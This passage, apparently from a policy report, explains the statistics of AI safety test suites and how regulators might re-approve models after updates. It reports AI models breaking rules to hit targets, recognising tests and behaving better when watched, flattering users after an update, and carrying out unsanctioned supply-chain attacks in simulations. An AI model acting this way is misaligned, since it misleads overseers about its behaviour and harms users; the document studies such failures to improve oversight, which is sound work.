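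Existing AI tests are large enough to detect common failures but much too small to detect rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the result supports an upper limit of 0.57% on its failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

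For rare and severe harms, Kaur recommends tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of skilled attackers breaks an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. If one campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed 0.1% of the prompts on a fixed list and an acceptable one failed half as many, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a row to shift the odds as much. These rates are hypothetical. A laboratory can measure the attackers' success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe, but Kaur found that almost no laboratories publish the result. A campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

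### A score just under the limit

Most runs produce some failures. If a model fails 45 of 1,000 independent items, its measured rate is 4.5%, which passes a 5% limit. To see how much luck could have moved that figure, multiply the failure rate by the success rate, divide by the number of items and take the square root. The result is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.045 × 0.955/1,000) ≈ 0.66 percentage points

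The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 3.2% to 5.8% here, so a true rate above the limit would fit the result quite well. Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the number of items and the standard error be published beside every score.

The regulator can deal with this uncertainty in two ways, one of which wrongly passes more models while the other wrongly fails more. If the score must not exceed 5%, a model whose true rate is 6% passes about one time in ten. If the upper bound must be below 5%, the model may fail no more than 38 of the 1,000 items, and a model with an acceptable true rate of 4.5% passes only about one time in six.

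Testing more items helps both the regulator and the developer, but the number needed grows quickly as the measured rate approaches the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) also found when certifying software agents in simulations. A measured rate of 4.5% would need roughly 6,600 items before its upper bound fell below 5%. A developer that wants approval with fewer items therefore has a good reason to build a model whose rate is well below the limit.

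These intervals are calculated as if the items were a sample from a much larger population of requests. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises the agency's February 2026 report AI 800-3, separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the score on the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy is the score the model would get on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so a clear difference between two models on the benchmark may be unclear on the wider set. An approval concerns requests that users have yet to write, so it needs the wider interval.

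### Items that repeat each other

Test writers often save money by taking one scenario and rewording it. Suppose the 1,000 items are 100 scenarios in ten wordings each. If a model fails one wording, it will probably fail some of the others, so the tenth wording adds less information than the first. The correlation within a scenario, written ρ, measures this. At 0 the wordings are independent, and at 1 they all pass or fail together. With m wordings per scenario, the effective sample size is:

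effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 items. The interval around the 4.5% score widens to between 1.5% and 7.5%. A clean run would support a bound of about 1.6% instead of 0.3%. Kaur warns that using an effective size in the clean-run formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering.

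Adding more wordings of each scenario hardly helps. With a hundred, the test would have 10,000 items but an effective size of 198, and no number of wordings could raise it above 200. The laboratory would learn more from 300 scenarios with one wording each.

The size of the effect varies by test. Miller measured it on two reading tests using Anthropic's models. On one, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On the other, the standard error was only 10% larger than the simple formula gives.

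A clean record can look much better than it is when testers count runs instead of scenarios. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) placed models in 40 simulated jobs where breaking a rule would help to meet a performance target. Each job had two versions of the instructions, which made 80 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of them. Li and colleagues counted the 40 jobs and reported an upper bound of 8.81% on the violation rate. The formula above gives 7.2%, because they used a slightly stricter two-sided interval. Treating the 80 runs as independent would have roughly halved their figure.

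### From tested to untested members

The clean-run formula also works with models in place of items. Suppose officials pick three members of a large family at random and all three pass. If a share f of the family would fail, the chance of three passes is (1 − f)³. When f is 63%, that chance is 0.37³, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, three passes can't rule out that up to 63% of the family would fail. To bring that upper limit under 5%, officials would need to pick 59 models at random and have them all pass.

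Few families have 59 members, and a pass shows hardly more in a small family. If two models in a family of five would fail, officials can choose three to test in ten ways, only one of which avoids both bad models. A random choice would therefore miss both 10% of the time, which is too often for a pass to rule this case out at the 95% level.

Longer tests don't solve this. If the laboratory gave each of the three members 100,000 items, it would know their failure rates very precisely, but it would still have tested only three models.

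The conclusion about untested members therefore depends on having a reason to expect them to behave alike. Shared weights are the strongest reason, as Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary mistakes. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added only about seven points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about eight. In a second dataset, where average agreement was 60%, a Llama model that handles images agreed 97% of the time with the text-only Llama model that Meta appears to have built it from.

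Sibling models without common weights can differ sharply. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day as two sizes of one open model. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports that they gave different decisions on 15 of 50 approve-or-decline cases. The smaller model approved 17 and the larger one 6. Each model ran every case three times and almost always repeated its decision, so random variation between runs explains little of the gap. With only 50 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

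Even when two models share weights, how similar they are depends on the score used to compare them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all test questions, but 0.46 on the average of two benchmarks, the kind of score a leaderboard ranks by. The second correlation was lower because the smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the random variation and the versions were less similar on it. Officials who rely on similarity should measure it on the score that the pass mark uses.

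They can then calculate an upper limit on a copy's failure rate. If the tested model fails at most 0.3% of the time, and a compressed copy fails at most one percentage point more often than its original, the copy fails at most 1.3% of the time. If each premise has 95% confidence, the conclusion has at least 90%. The one-point limit needs its own evidence, which a large sample of models can help provide. A laboratory could compare 59 compressed copies with their originals over several years. If none exceeded the limit, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of copies made the same way from similar models would exceed it.

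### Passing on a later try

A model with a true failure rate of 6% has about a 10% chance of passing a 5% limit on 1,000 items. That chance grows if its developer may keep trying with fresh items. If c is the chance of a lucky pass on one try, the chance of at least one pass in k independent tries is:

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If each independent try has a 10% chance of passing, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, in five tries and 65% in ten. To keep that chance below 10% across five tries, a regulator would have to lower the maximum number of failures from 50 to about 44.

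Developers can also make their tries outside the government's laboratory. Yang and Chen recount that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking site before one release and published the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice for a developer whose variants average 1,200 points. Testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though the models were no better. A developer with weaker models could overtake a stronger rival that submitted only one.

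Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces the benefit of extra tries. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how closely the variants' results are assumed to be correlated. An outsider can't narrow this range because the losing variants and their scores stay private. In a family approval, the luckiest variant's result would also count for variants that scored worse.

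A regulator can make the correction if it asks developers to declare every variant they ran on the suite. If a developer has really repaired a model, the regulator should retest it on new items. Yang and Chen's correction does not cover developers who adjust a model in response to its score, since they may be fitting it to the test.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

When a developer replaces a tested version, officials want to know whether the new one fails more often. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that nothing has changed, though people commonly assume it does. Suppose the old version fails 30 of 1,000 items and the new one fails 38 of another 1,000. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the new version's failure rate could still be up to 2.1 percentage points higher. A smaller test makes a significant difference harder to find, so a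 developer could pass a check for significance by testing less.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden the other way. Officials first choose a margin, the largest rise in failures that they would accept, and the new version passes only if the upper bound on the rise is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) advises choosing the margin from knowledge of the subject, so that smaller differences have no practical importance. With a one-sided 5% test and separate items for each version, the number of items per version is:

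n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and d is the margin. The value 1.645 gives a version that is worse by the full margin at most a 5% chance of being cleared, and 0.842 gives an equally good version an 80% chance. If both versions fail 3% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, n is 6.18 × 0.0582 / 0.0001, or about 3,600. The smallest rise that a suite of 1,000 items could rule out is about 1.9 points. If the new version is slightly worse, at 3.5%, the laboratory would need about 15,500 items to show that it is within the one-point margin.

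Giving both versions the same items can greatly reduce these numbers. The part of the formula in square brackets then becomes the share of items that exactly one version fails. If that share is 2%, about 1,240 items are enough. Versions with closely related weights should differ on few items, so their relationship means the check needs fewer items as well as being more likely to succeed.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used paired tests to examine a way of speeding up a model, in which a smaller model drafts the text and the main model checks it. With a margin of three points in either direction, 25 of 27 comparisons showed no meaningful change. The other two were ability tests with identical scores, which the statistical method could not handle.

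A test can also be inconclusive. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether four-bit copies of coding models were at most three points worse than less compressed ones on 542 tasks. The copy with 3 billion weights passed easily. After a correction for testing several sizes, the copies with 1.5 and 7 billion weights narrowly missed the 5% standard (p = 0.051 for both). That result doesn't show that they were worse, but an official who had set the rule in advance would have had to order more tests.

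Li and colleagues compared nine product lines with their predecessors on the same 40 jobs. The rate of rule-breaking rose in four and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose by 22.8 points from version 4.1 to 4.20, and GPT's by 14.9 points from 5.1 to 5.5. Gemini Pro's fall of 11.8 points could have been chance. A test of that size can catch a large deterioration, but it can't rule out a small one.

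### Errors that no interval measures

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which test items are sampled. The model in the earlier example misbehaves in 5% of real conversations but in only 1% of test items, because it recognises most tests. Its interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.6% on 1,000 items and from 0.8% to 1.2% on 10,000. The longer test estimates the 1% rate more precisely, but its interval still excludes the 5% rate.

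Kaur argues more generally that a clean result sets no upper bound on failures in use unless officials also assume something about how the test items relate to real requests. The failures could all occur on requests that users send often but the test leaves out. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not measure how well the tests match real attackers' requests. Li and colleagues state that their 40 jobs cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen in use or to certify a model as safe.

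Marking can add a larger error than sampling. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had one AI judge mark them under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on the same answers. The ordinary 95% sampling interval around the lower figure is only about 10% to 17%, which doesn't include the higher one. A regulator with a 15% limit would have approved or rejected the model depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points.

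Fixing the instructions means that the same judge scores every member of a family. That judge could still be too strict or too lenient, and the study did not include the human marking that could have shown whether it was. Zhang suggests reporting the range of scores across several wordings, and an official could publish that range next to the confidence interval.

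## Deciding whether an approval survives an update

When a developer updates an approved model, officials have test scores for a version that customers may no longer be using. They can let the approval stand, repeat some of the tests, or repeat them all. The right choice depends on how much models change between versions and whether officials hear about a change in time to act.

### How much one update can change

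In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built. AISI told models to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was selling by September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

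AISI spent five months building the network, planted no route into it, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had no login details and had to find weaknesses for themselves. But several conditions that Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists made the task easier than a real attack:

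- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated security software protected the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.
- An error in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

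The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but not of what a customer could do with the public product. By the clean-run formula, 12 successes in 12 runs put the true success rate in this set-up above 78%, at 95% confidence. If a regulator had approved OpenAI's product line in July because Sol could not break into such a network, the finding would not have held for the line's newest model about two months later.

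Part of the jump comes from the kind of test. When a task requires many steps in a row, a model that fails one step fails the whole task. If an attack has 20 steps and a model manages each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about once in 87 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Scores rise more gradually on tests made of many separate tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave both versions 226 hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Officials who want a warning before a model crosses a line should score the intermediate steps as well as the final result.

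Other measures moved in different directions between the same two versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes the new model as better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These findings are compatible because they concern different behaviours. An official who repeated only the jailbreak test or only the supply-chain test would have recorded an improvement or a decline, respectively, but would not have learned that the model had become much better at hacking.

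A model can change while keeping its name. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two equally able versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in five. The later checkpoint also completed an industrial control simulation that no previous model had completed, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the gap.

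### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A small update can also cause problems. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

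OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it. In its review, the company explained that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, because people often press thumbs-up for an answer that agrees with them.

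The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch did not cover sycophancy, and it released the update. Re-running a fixed government suite would also have missed the problem unless the suite included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said it should have given more weight to the testers and would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

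A re-test therefore needs a period when people simply use the new version and report anything odd. Their impressions are a poor basis for a pass mark, but the laboratory can use them to decide what to measure next.

### Changes by hosts and customers

A model's behavior can change even if its weights don't. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computer systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said its own evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

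A regulator who tracked only model versions would not have noticed the problem, because the name, weights and identifier were all unchanged. Officials would have had to sample the live service to find it, and a small sample might still have missed it at the start, when fewer than one request in a hundred was misrouted.

Customers can change a model much more by fine-tuning it. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When asked open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. A re-test limited to programming would have missed this, so officials should not choose tests based only on the subject of the new training data.

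Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard the developer built in. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". An approval that relies on such filtering should not cover a fine-tuned copy until someone has tested that copy. Compressed copies also need testing, because the bias that appeared in three-bit copies did not change the standard quality scores.

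A model's score can change between versions, and the change is easy to misread. In 2023, a team from Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Two Princeton researchers then pointed out that every number on the list was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out whether the numbers were prime. A re-test that uses yes-or-no questions needs some where the right answer is yes and some where it is no, or a change in the model's usual answer may look like a lost ability.

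### How GPT-5.6 reached federal agencies

OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its service for programmers had obtained FedRAMP authorisation at the "Moderate" level (OpenAI, 2026). By 4 August, as Kelley reported, government users could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, so an authorisation granted before the model went on sale had given them access to it.

GPT-5.6 went through government tests before its general release. OpenAI postponed that release in June at the request of federal officials, although the June executive order creates no power to block a model. OpenAI gave early access only to approved partners, whose names it passed to the government. CAISI ran extra tests with help from OpenAI's specialists, and the Commerce Department then cleared the release, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*.

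Neither that clearance nor the FedRAMP authorisation addressed whether GPT-5.6 gives correct advice on subjects such as disability benefits. The name also covers three products: Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna. If CAISI tested only Sol, the strongest, the result would be weak evidence of how well Luna resists jailbreaks.

FedRAMP's update rules make this sequence normal. Cloud providers used to need the government's permission for a significant change to an authorised service. In February 2026 FedRAMP announced in *Delivering Significant Change* that providers could switch to notifying agencies. It reasoned that the old rule encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products, which then fell behind the commercial ones.

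FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by their effect on security. Providers make routine changes, such as ordinary patches, without formal notice. They must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing an "adaptive" change. They must give notice of a "transformative" change at least 30 business days before starting it, and again at least 10 business days before. A provider that wants a different class of certification needs a new assessment.

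Adding a model to an AI service that FedRAMP has already approved is one example of an adaptive change, provided that this does not expose agency data to new services. Services on FedRAMP's faster route could adopt these rules from 4 July 2026. If OpenAI had done so by August, it could have offered GPT-5.6 to agencies and told them about the change up to two weeks later. A new AI feature that uses agency data in a different way, such as for training, counts as transformative.

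This makes sense for a programme concerned with data security, since swapping one model for another on the same servers may not affect how well documents are protected. But replacing a model that never beat Zero Energy with one that always does falls into the same category as replacing a database. The provider also chooses the category. FedRAMP's 2025 draft guidance made the provider "solely responsible" for that choice, and the current rules require it to keep records that FedRAMP can request. FedRAMP can require a provider under a formal corrective plan to get approval in advance. Otherwise, FedRAMP expects agency officials to account for the risk that providers will change their services.

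### GSA's contract clause

The clause that GSA issued on 28 September 2026 gives officials earlier notice. A contractor must tell the government in writing 30 calendar days before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If a provider decides to retire a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of the provider's notice, and must make best efforts to offer the successor.

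If a company subject to both sets of rules finished adding a model to its government service on Monday 1 March 2027, GSA's clause would require notice by 30 January, while FedRAMP's rules would allow it to wait until 15 March. An official who monitored only FedRAMP notices could learn of the new model six weeks after the purchasing office did.

The clause also gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that "materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the model less truthful or less capable, as Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA has not set a numerical threshold for "materially". A contractor whose model goes from failing 3% of harmful prompts to failing 4% could argue either way, and one that never repeats its tests would have nothing to report. An official could partly fix this by stating in the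 contract how large a change must be reported and naming a test suite with enough items to detect it.

Officials can also test the model themselves, because the final clause keeps the March draft's testing right. It also lets the government suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems.

That freedom worries some of the people who wanted government testing. The clause lets officials test for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports checking models for bias but does not know what the second term means. She fears that officials could use it to exclude a company whose output they dislike. A fixed suite with pass marks set in advance would ease some of this concern, because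 a vendor could check the reason for a suspension against its score.

The clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The June draft would have covered any contract in which a language model processed government data (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October for new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to older contracts (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

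Purchasing deals also cover new versions without naming them. In September 2026, GSA agreed a discount on "ChatGPT models" that lasts until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about five months, so the deal will probably outlast every model that was on sale when it began. Thirty days' notice of each successor would give officials their main chance to test it before agencies switch.

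### European rules for models that keep changing

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its original case for accepting the model's risks. The cause could be further training, new tools, more computing power per answer or a serious incident. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable model on the market at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

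This approach can catch changes that a fixed list of events would miss, such as a new attack or an unexpected use that undermines the argument even though the model stays the same. It works only if the developer states its argument precisely in the first report. A developer that wrote "the model cannot complete our hardest network attack" would know its argument had failed once the model completed that attack, but one that wrote "the model's cyber risk is acceptable" could find a way to keep making that claim. The approach also relies on the developer to judge first whether its own case still holds.

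The European standards body ETSI has specified a way to assess AI systems continuously in its document TS 104 008. A company first turns its legal and contractual duties into measurable requirements with thresholds. Automated tools then collect logs, test results and data samples and compare them with those thresholds, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. A new cycle can start on a set date or after an event such as a model update, a shift in the incoming data or an odd result. Each cycle produces an updated statement of whether the system still conforms, with links to the evidence.

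A company can run this process and record its own status, or give outside auditors access to the evidence. A certification body can also use the results, so that a certificate reflects the system's current behaviour. Outside review is more convincing for a government approval, because a company that sets its own thresholds and judges its own results has little reason to find a failure.

Continuous testing would suit faults like Anthropic's, which came and went within weeks, but it has two weaknesses for language models. Running a suite every day through a company's service makes the questions more likely to leak. Automated tools can also compare only the quantities that somebody thought to define, so a system that measured accuracy, bias and privacy could have reported full conformity throughout the period when GPT-4o was flattering users.

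### Change plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, lets manufacturers agree on future updates when they first apply. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

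1. a description of the specific changes it intends to make;
2. a protocol for making and checking them, including the data, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker of software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. It might promise to release an update only if the update finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old version on a set of images kept aside for testing. If the update passes, the maker can release it to hospitals without a new application. If it fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours too, would normally need a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

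Agreeing on a plan in advance removes the argument about whether an update is "material", because both sides settle the question before either knows which answer would suit them. It also rewards a developer for predicting its own changes. The approach is hard to copy for general-purpose models because an update can affect thousands of jobs, while an X-ray program has one job and a right answer for each image. GPT-4o's update could have passed under such a plan. OpenAI might have described it as an improvement based on user feedback, agreed to run its usual tests, and met every condition.

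Plans of this kind fit the narrower changes to a model family, such as a new compressed copy, a stricter filter or a move to another host. For a compressed copy, the developer could agree to test the original and the copy on the same items and release the copy only if its failure rate is at most one percentage point higher. Further training is much harder to plan for, because nobody can yet list in advance what it will change.

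### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators approve new versions of existing aircraft without starting certification again, and the 737 MAX is the best-known failure of that method. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and certified the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to that approval. For a new version, the manufacturer concentrates on the parts that differ from the earlier model, and some unchanged parts can stay under older standards.

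The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like the previous 737, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed conditions and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. It then relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly.

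An international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the certification in 2019 and found that Boeing had not kept the certification documents up to date as MCAS changed, and that information about the system reached the FAA in fragments, so nobody there assessed it as a whole. Boeing and its customers also had a commercial reason to treat the MAX as a familiar aircraft, because pilots who already flew the 737 could then move to it without simulator training. The manual airlines gave their pilots did not describe MCAS.

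In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it out of service until November 2020.

The new hazard came from the effort to keep the aircraft similar to the earlier version. The engines changed the handling, the software hid the change, and reviewers checking for differences saw a small addition to a known design. AI developers also add components to make a new model resemble an old one. If a developer trains a far more capable model and puts stricter filters on it, the product may refuse the same requests as its predecessor and get the same score on a test of harmful answers. The official would see no difference until somebody got past the filters, so a re-test after new training should include a run with the safeguards off.

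Reviewing only the differences is harder for an AI model than for an aircraft, because training can alter any of the model's weights and no engineering drawing shows what each one does. But repeating the whole test is much cheaper for a model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, while building the test took five months of work. Once a suite exists, the price of computing is a weak reason to skip it, though staff time and delay are better reasons.

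### Sorting a year of changes

A workable rule has to sort changes using facts that officials can check. Suppose the approved family consists of the large model, the small model, the compressed copy and the restricted version described earlier, without the agency's fine-tuned copy. Testing it fully takes five runs, one for each risk. The rule could be:

- **Notify** when the weights, safeguards and tools stay the same, or when users move to a version that has already passed. The laboratory sends 300 ordinary requests to the live service as a quick probe.
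- **Partial re-test** when the developer changes something around the weights or compresses them, or when outsiders discover a new attack. The laboratory repeats the tests for the risks that the change could affect.
- **Full re-test** when anyone has trained the model further, when officials cannot find out what changed, or when a probe or partial re-test gives a bad result.

The table applies this rule to ten changes in one year.

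| Month | Change | Decision | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The host moves the models to new chips | Notify | Probe only |
| February | The developer tightens the biology filter | Partial | Jailbreaks, needless refusals |
| March | The developer lets the models work ten times longer on a problem | Partial | Help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| April | The developer compresses the cheap copy from four bits to three | Partial | Biased decisions, jailbreaks |
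| June | The developer trains the large model further to make it friendlier | Full | All five |
| August | A newly pretrained large model joins the family | Full | All five |
| September | Researchers publish a new jailbreak, and the models stay the same | Partial | Jailbreaks |
| October | The developer retires June's version and moves its users to August's | Notify | Probe only |
| November | The developer adds live web search | Partial | Factual errors, jailbreaks |
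| December | The developer renames the product | Notify | Probe only |

The laboratory does 18 runs over the year, compared with 50 if it repeated everything each time. The March and June decisions may look too strict. The March change leaves the weights alone, but AISI has shown that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. The June update sounds cosmetic, but GPT-4o's update did too.

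The risk with "notify" is that a fault goes unseen. If the move to new chips in January spoiled 0.8% of answers, as Anthropic's misrouting did at first, the probe of 300 requests would contain no spoiled answers about one time in eleven. More often it would contain two or three, which a busy official could dismiss as ordinary errors. Agencies' own checks may catch some of the faults the probe misses, and a second probe a month later would catch a fault that had grown.

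A partial re-test may repeat the wrong tests. Nobody choosing tests after an update that makes a biology filter stricter would think to check for bias, so if the filter treated questions in one language as suspicious, the re-test would miss it. The laboratory could add one test chosen at random from those it had planned to skip. This would bring the year's total to 23 runs, and if one of the skipped tests would reveal an unforeseen problem, the laboratory would catch it about a quarter to a third of the time. It would also stop a developer from knowing which tests it could safely neglect.

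A full re-test can take longer than the 30 days' notice that GSA's clause provides. If the laboratory needs six weeks, agencies must either switch before the results arrive or keep the old version for as long as the provider offers it. Keeping the old version can also be less safe. An agency that kept GPT-5.6 Sol while officials tested GPT-6 Astra would have had a model that refused 59% of cyber jailbreaks when one that refused 91.5% was available. Officials can reduce the delay by asking for access before release and running the most important tests first.

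Small changes also add up. Suppose officials accept any new version whose failure rate is at most one percentage point higher than that of the version before. A model that began with a failure rate of 3% could reach 9% after six updates, even though every update passed. To prevent this, the laboratory should compare each new version with the one it originally tested, as well as with its immediate predecessor, and should keep the original pass mark. If the provider retires the original version, the laboratory needs the stored answers from the first test, because it can no longer generate new ones.

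Finally, every approval needs an expiry date, in case officials never learn of a change. AISI's measurements of cyber ability show how hard it is to choose that date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An official who wanted each approval to end before the task length tripled would have set it to last a little over a year in November, but only about seven and a half months in February. An approval based on a test of factual accuracy could last much longer, since a frozen model keeps what it learned, although some of those facts, such as tax rules, may go out of date.

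## Applying an approval to an agency's own deployment

Even if officials re-test a family after every update, they learn only how its models behave in a laboratory. An agency that deploys one of these models writes standing instructions for it, connects it to the agency's own documents and tools, adds or removes filters, rents it from a particular host and sometimes sets several AI agents to work together. The weights stay the same, so the identifier in the agency's software still matches the one on the approval, even if the model no longer behaves as it did in the tests.

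### Standing instructions

In July 2025, Grok's automated account on X, which replied to users, published antisemitic posts. xAI blamed the software around the model, and its statement in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company traced the fault to an update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, to code that fed into the bot. The instructions involved told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The update also made Grok draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones, and was live for 16 hours.

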